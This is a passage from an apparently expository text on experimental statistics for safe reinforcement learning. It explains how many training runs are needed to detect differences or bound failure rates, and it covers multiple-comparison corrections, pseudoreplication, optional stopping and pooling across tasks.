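Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests, so each of the 21 tests would have to reach p < 0.0024. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with α/k, where *k* is the number of tests, then the next smallest with α/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose a new method beats three baselines with p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the first difference is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are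 significant.

Correcting for 21 comparisons raises the number of runs needed to detect a difference equal to the spread from 16 to about 31. This is a smaller increase than looking for a difference half as large, which would take 63 runs even without the correction. Declaring one main comparison in advance avoids the extra runs that the correction requires.

A low p-value doesn't show that a difference is large enough to matter, even after correction. On new maps, Reveron-Fonseca's agent with memory did 3.3 points better than an agent of equal size that had no memory but was given the time (p = 0.041 after Holm's correction). The plan had set a minimum difference of 15 points for claiming that memory was responsible, so the claim failed.

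### Failures that a small experiment misses

If one run in five gets stuck, the probability that none of *n* runs gets stuck is 0.8ⁿ. That is 51 per cent with 3 runs, 11 per cent with 10 and 1 per cent with 20.

For the two drone methods, a three-run experiment will therefore mislead about half the time. In those cases, method A scores 14.1 in all three runs, method B scores 12 in all three, and neither shows any spread. A looks clearly better, although a fifth of its drones never learn to deliver. A version of the formula that allows unequal spreads gives about 45 runs of each method to show reliably that B has the higher average.

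After *n* runs without a violation, the highest violation rate compatible with the data at one-sided 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten such runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent. For larger *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*. It falls below 10 per cent after 29 runs without a violation, below 5 per cent after 59, and below 1 per cent after 299. Corazza and colleagues trained 50 runs for each method. Even if all 50 were free of violations, the data would be compatible with a rate of almost 6 per cent.

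These limits apply to the share of *runs* that produce an unsafe policy, so testing ten policies for a million episodes each still gives a sample of only ten. A shield with a valid proof doesn't need repeated runs to establish its safety, because the proof covers every run. No practical number of runs gives comparable assurance for a Lagrangian method.

### The CRAX study of seeds

Tomilin and colleagues used their fast simulator to measure how precision grows with the number of runs. They trained seven safe methods and plain PPO 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks, 1,280 runs in all. They calculated the 95 per cent interval around the average final score for different numbers of runs, and expressed half its width as a percentage of that average. The figures for two, three and five runs are averages over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost.

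| Runs | Reported half-width | t/√n | 1.96/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 8.98 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 40% | 2.48 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 22% | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 20 | about 30% on the hardest tasks | 0.47 | 0.44 |

With three runs, the bands around the learning curves overlapped for most of training, and the order of the methods was unclear. But on two tasks, the arm that reaches for targets and the robot that pushes a block, the three runs happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrower than the one from 20 runs. A researcher who saw only those three results could not have known that the next 17 would contradict them.

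Tomilin and colleagues conclude that gains past five runs are small on most tasks, although they use ten for their own main results. Much of the early improvement comes from the formula for the interval rather than from the agents. A t-interval has a half-width of t/√n standard deviations, where *t* is the threshold for *n* runs. This factor falls sevenfold between two and five runs whatever the data, because two runs give almost no information about the spread. A normal interval, which uses 1.96 for every *n*, would narrow much less. Between three and five runs, the reported widths shrink by a factor of 1.8. The expected factor is 2.0 for a t-interval and 1.3 for a normal interval, so the reported widths behave like t-intervals.

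Runs beyond the fifth still narrow the confidence interval, but more slowly. If the spread stays the same, a half-width of 22 per cent at five runs falls to about 13 per cent at ten and 8 per cent at 20. How much that gain matters depends on the difference between the methods. A half-width of 22 per cent at five runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 18 per cent of the average. For the difference between two such methods, the interval from five runs each is about ±26 per cent, which is too wide to reliably separate methods that are 10 per cent apart. The power to detect that 10 per cent difference is about 12 per cent with five runs per method, 22 per cent with ten and 41 per cent with 20. Reaching 80 per cent power takes about 50 runs per method.

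An average over tasks also hides very different needs. On the easiest tasks, where ten runs give a half-width of 5 per cent, about eight or nine runs are enough to detect a 10 per cent difference. On pushing, on the spider's walk with raised feet and on the walker's path between hazards, the half-width at ten runs is about 30 per cent, and the same difference needs roughly 280 runs. (Percentages of the average are a slightly awkward unit here, because they become huge when the average is near zero. The spider task reaches 382 per cent with two runs.)

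In the main text, the figure for the hardest tasks is still about 30 per cent at 20 runs. If the spread had stayed constant, the extra ten runs should have cut it to about 20 per cent. A likely reason they did not is that an occasional run learns nothing useful, and the measured spread widens once the sample includes one.

Results on the pushing task need particular caution because this is also the task where a smaller clip setting reversed the ranking, with three runs per setting. Luck is unlikely to explain such large gains in three methods at once, but close agreement among three runs on this task does not show that the results are precise.

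### How many runs do papers use?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found in 2021 that three to ten runs were common. The 2026 studies below are examples rather than a survey. Each entry gives the smallest difference in averages that the study's number of runs can detect with 80 per cent power, in units of the spread between runs. It also gives how high the failure rate could still be if no run fails.

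| Runs | Example | Detectable difference | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keswani and colleagues, learning from fixed datasets | 3.1 | 63% |
| 5 | *PowerZooJax*, electricity grids | 2.0 | 45% |
| 10 | Tomilin and colleagues, simulated robots | 1.3 | 26% |
| 20 | Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, Pac-Man | 0.9 | 14% |
| 50 | Corazza and colleagues, small grids | 0.6 | 6% |
| 100 | Brorholt and colleagues, learned shields | 0.4 | 3% |

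The larger numbers of runs come mostly from small environments where each run takes little compute, but runs vary most for methods that use deep networks and simulated robots.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go unnoticed with only three training runs. The paper's method, FOCAL, learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. The researchers trained it three times on each of 26 tasks and tested each policy for 20 episodes. They called the method safe on a task if its average cost, measured in multiples of the cost limit, was at most 1. By this rule, it was safe on all 26.

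On one of these tasks, in which a car drives to a series of goals, FOCAL's cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about 1.9 times the limit, so one trained car in three was clearly unsafe in its test. The 95 per cent t-interval for the average extends to 3.4 times the limit, although it is only a rough guide with data this skewed. The same problem affects LSPC, one of FOCAL's baselines. Its cost on a swimming task is 0.62 ± 1.07, which again means one run near 1.9 and two near zero, and the table counts it as safe too.

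With too few runs, some significance tests cannot give a significant result, however large the difference between methods. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run parts of an electricity grid, trains each method five times and compares methods with a paired sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as extreme as the real one. Five pairs have only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

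The benchmark avoids this limit by pairing individual test episodes. With 10 to 50 episodes per run, this gives 50 to 250 pairs, but they all come from five trained policies per method. Krishnamachari uses the term pseudoreplication for this error of counting related observations as if they were independent. A significant result then shows that these particular policies differ, but it is weak evidence about the methods that produced them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, applies the same kind of test to whole runs. Some of its comparisons have 32 pairs, and it states that 200 test questions do not count as 200 training seeds.

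### Pilot runs

The formula needs a value for σ, which usually has to come from a few preliminary runs, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true σ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five runs. The required number of runs grows with the square of σ, so if a five-run pilot suggests 16 runs, the true requirement could be anywhere from 6 to 130. With a 20-run pilot, the range is 9 to 33.

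Small samples also underestimate the spread more often than not, so the formula tends to give too few runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, 17 runs are needed, but the formula gives 7 when the spread is estimated from an unlucky pilot of five. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final number above the one the formula gives. A researcher who cannot do 20 runs in total can take the spread from an earlier study of the same task and round it up.

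The pilot should supply σ but not Δ. A difference observed in five runs may be mostly luck, in which case an experiment sized to detect it would be too small to detect the real difference. It is better to set Δ to the smallest difference that would change someone's decision, such as the loss of reward at which a factory would reject the safer controller.

If the scores are far from normally distributed, simulation can replace the formula. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) first compared its method with four baselines using five runs each and found no significant difference on a noisy task. To find out why, the paper rescaled each method's five scores to a common average, drew new samples from them, multiplied the baseline's scores by 1.5 and applied the test. Across 4,000 simulated experiments, the test detected the difference 33 per cent of the time with five runs, 69 per cent with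 ten and 84 per cent with 15. With 15 real runs, all four comparisons had p < 0.002. The simulated powers may be a little high because they are based on the same five scores and so share the bootstrap's weakness.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

Training five runs, testing, and training five more if the result is disappointing raises the chance of a false alarm, because each test is another opportunity for one. If a researcher tests two equally good methods at the 5 per cent level after 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 13 per cent. With no upper limit on the number of runs, it approaches 100 per cent. Stopping early also exaggerates the difference, because the experiment ends when one method happens to be ahead.

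Researchers can test the results more than once during an experiment if the plan accounts for it. With four equally spaced tests, requiring p < 0.018 at each keeps the overall chance of a false positive near 5 per cent. Clinical trials have long used this approach, and *AdaStop* (2023) offers adaptive testing for comparing deep reinforcement-learning agents. Researchers can then stop after a few runs if the difference is large, and only close comparisons need the full number.

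A result can still be significant after an unplanned extension. Testing twice can at most double the chance of a false positive, so even if *Procedural Adversarial Learning* went from 5 to 15 runs because the first test had failed, p < 0.002 would become p < 0.004 at worst. A result of p = 0.04 could rise to 0.08 in the same way and would no longer be significant.

A researcher can also add runs until the interval is narrow enough, which is less harmful because the decision doesn't depend on which method is ahead. But a researcher who stops as soon as the interval looks narrow will stop at three runs if those three agree by chance, as they did on the two CRAX tasks. Setting a minimum of about ten runs guards against this.

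### Claiming that safety costs nothing

Researchers often want to show that a safe method earns as much reward as an unsafe one. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence for this, because an experiment with three runs will rarely find one even when the methods differ.

Krishnamachari describes the proper procedure for claiming that two methods are equal. Before the experiment, the researcher states the largest difference that would still count as equal. The claim is supported if the whole 95 per cent interval for the difference lies within that margin in both directions. If the methods really are equal and the margin is half the spread between runs, 80 per cent power takes about 84 runs of each method. Usually it is enough to show that the safe method isn't worse by more than the margin, which takes about 63 runs of each.

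Showing that a method's average cost is below a fixed limit takes fewer runs than comparing two methods, because the limit has no noise of its own. If the true average is 22, the limit is 25 and the standard deviation across runs is 6, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 25 runs. If the true average is 24, the test needs more than 200. Many runs are therefore needed to show that a method meets the limit when its average cost is just below it.

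### When only a few runs are affordable

Krishnamachari generally advises at least 10 runs and considers 30 comfortable. There is little reason to use fewer in fast simulators. A PPO run on the CRAX arm task takes 13 minutes, so 50 runs take about 11 hours on one graphics processor. On a real robot or with a large language model, even 10 runs may be impossible.

Even if all three runs of one method beat all three runs of another, the evidence that it is better is weak. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win this completely 10 per cent of the time. With four runs of each, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and with five, to less than 1 per cent. A few runs can therefore support a claim about a very large difference, provided the researcher reports every run and planned the comparison in advance.

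For smaller differences, a study can report the confidence interval and say which differences remain possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends these intervals over significance tests because they show both the size of an effect and its uncertainty. For example, "A earned 2 more per episode, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.3" shows that A may be much better and is unlikely to be much worse, which a reader couldn't learn from "no significant difference".

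The same paper recommends pooling tasks when each has only a few runs. The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these runs. Ten runs per game gave reliable bootstrap intervals for the score over the whole set, because they add up to 260 results. But the median score, which most papers on that benchmark reported, needed about 50 to 100 runs per game for a precise estimate. When the researchers artificially raised one algorithm's scores, detecting the improvement with the median took 25 runs per game for a 25 per cent increase and 100 for a 10 per cent increase.

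Pooling results across tasks can show that one method earns more reward on CRAX as a whole, but not that it does so on any particular task. Pooling costs can be dangerous, because a large violation on one task can be hidden by results from seven safe ones. With few runs, researchers should report safety results separately for each task and show every run's cost beside the limit.
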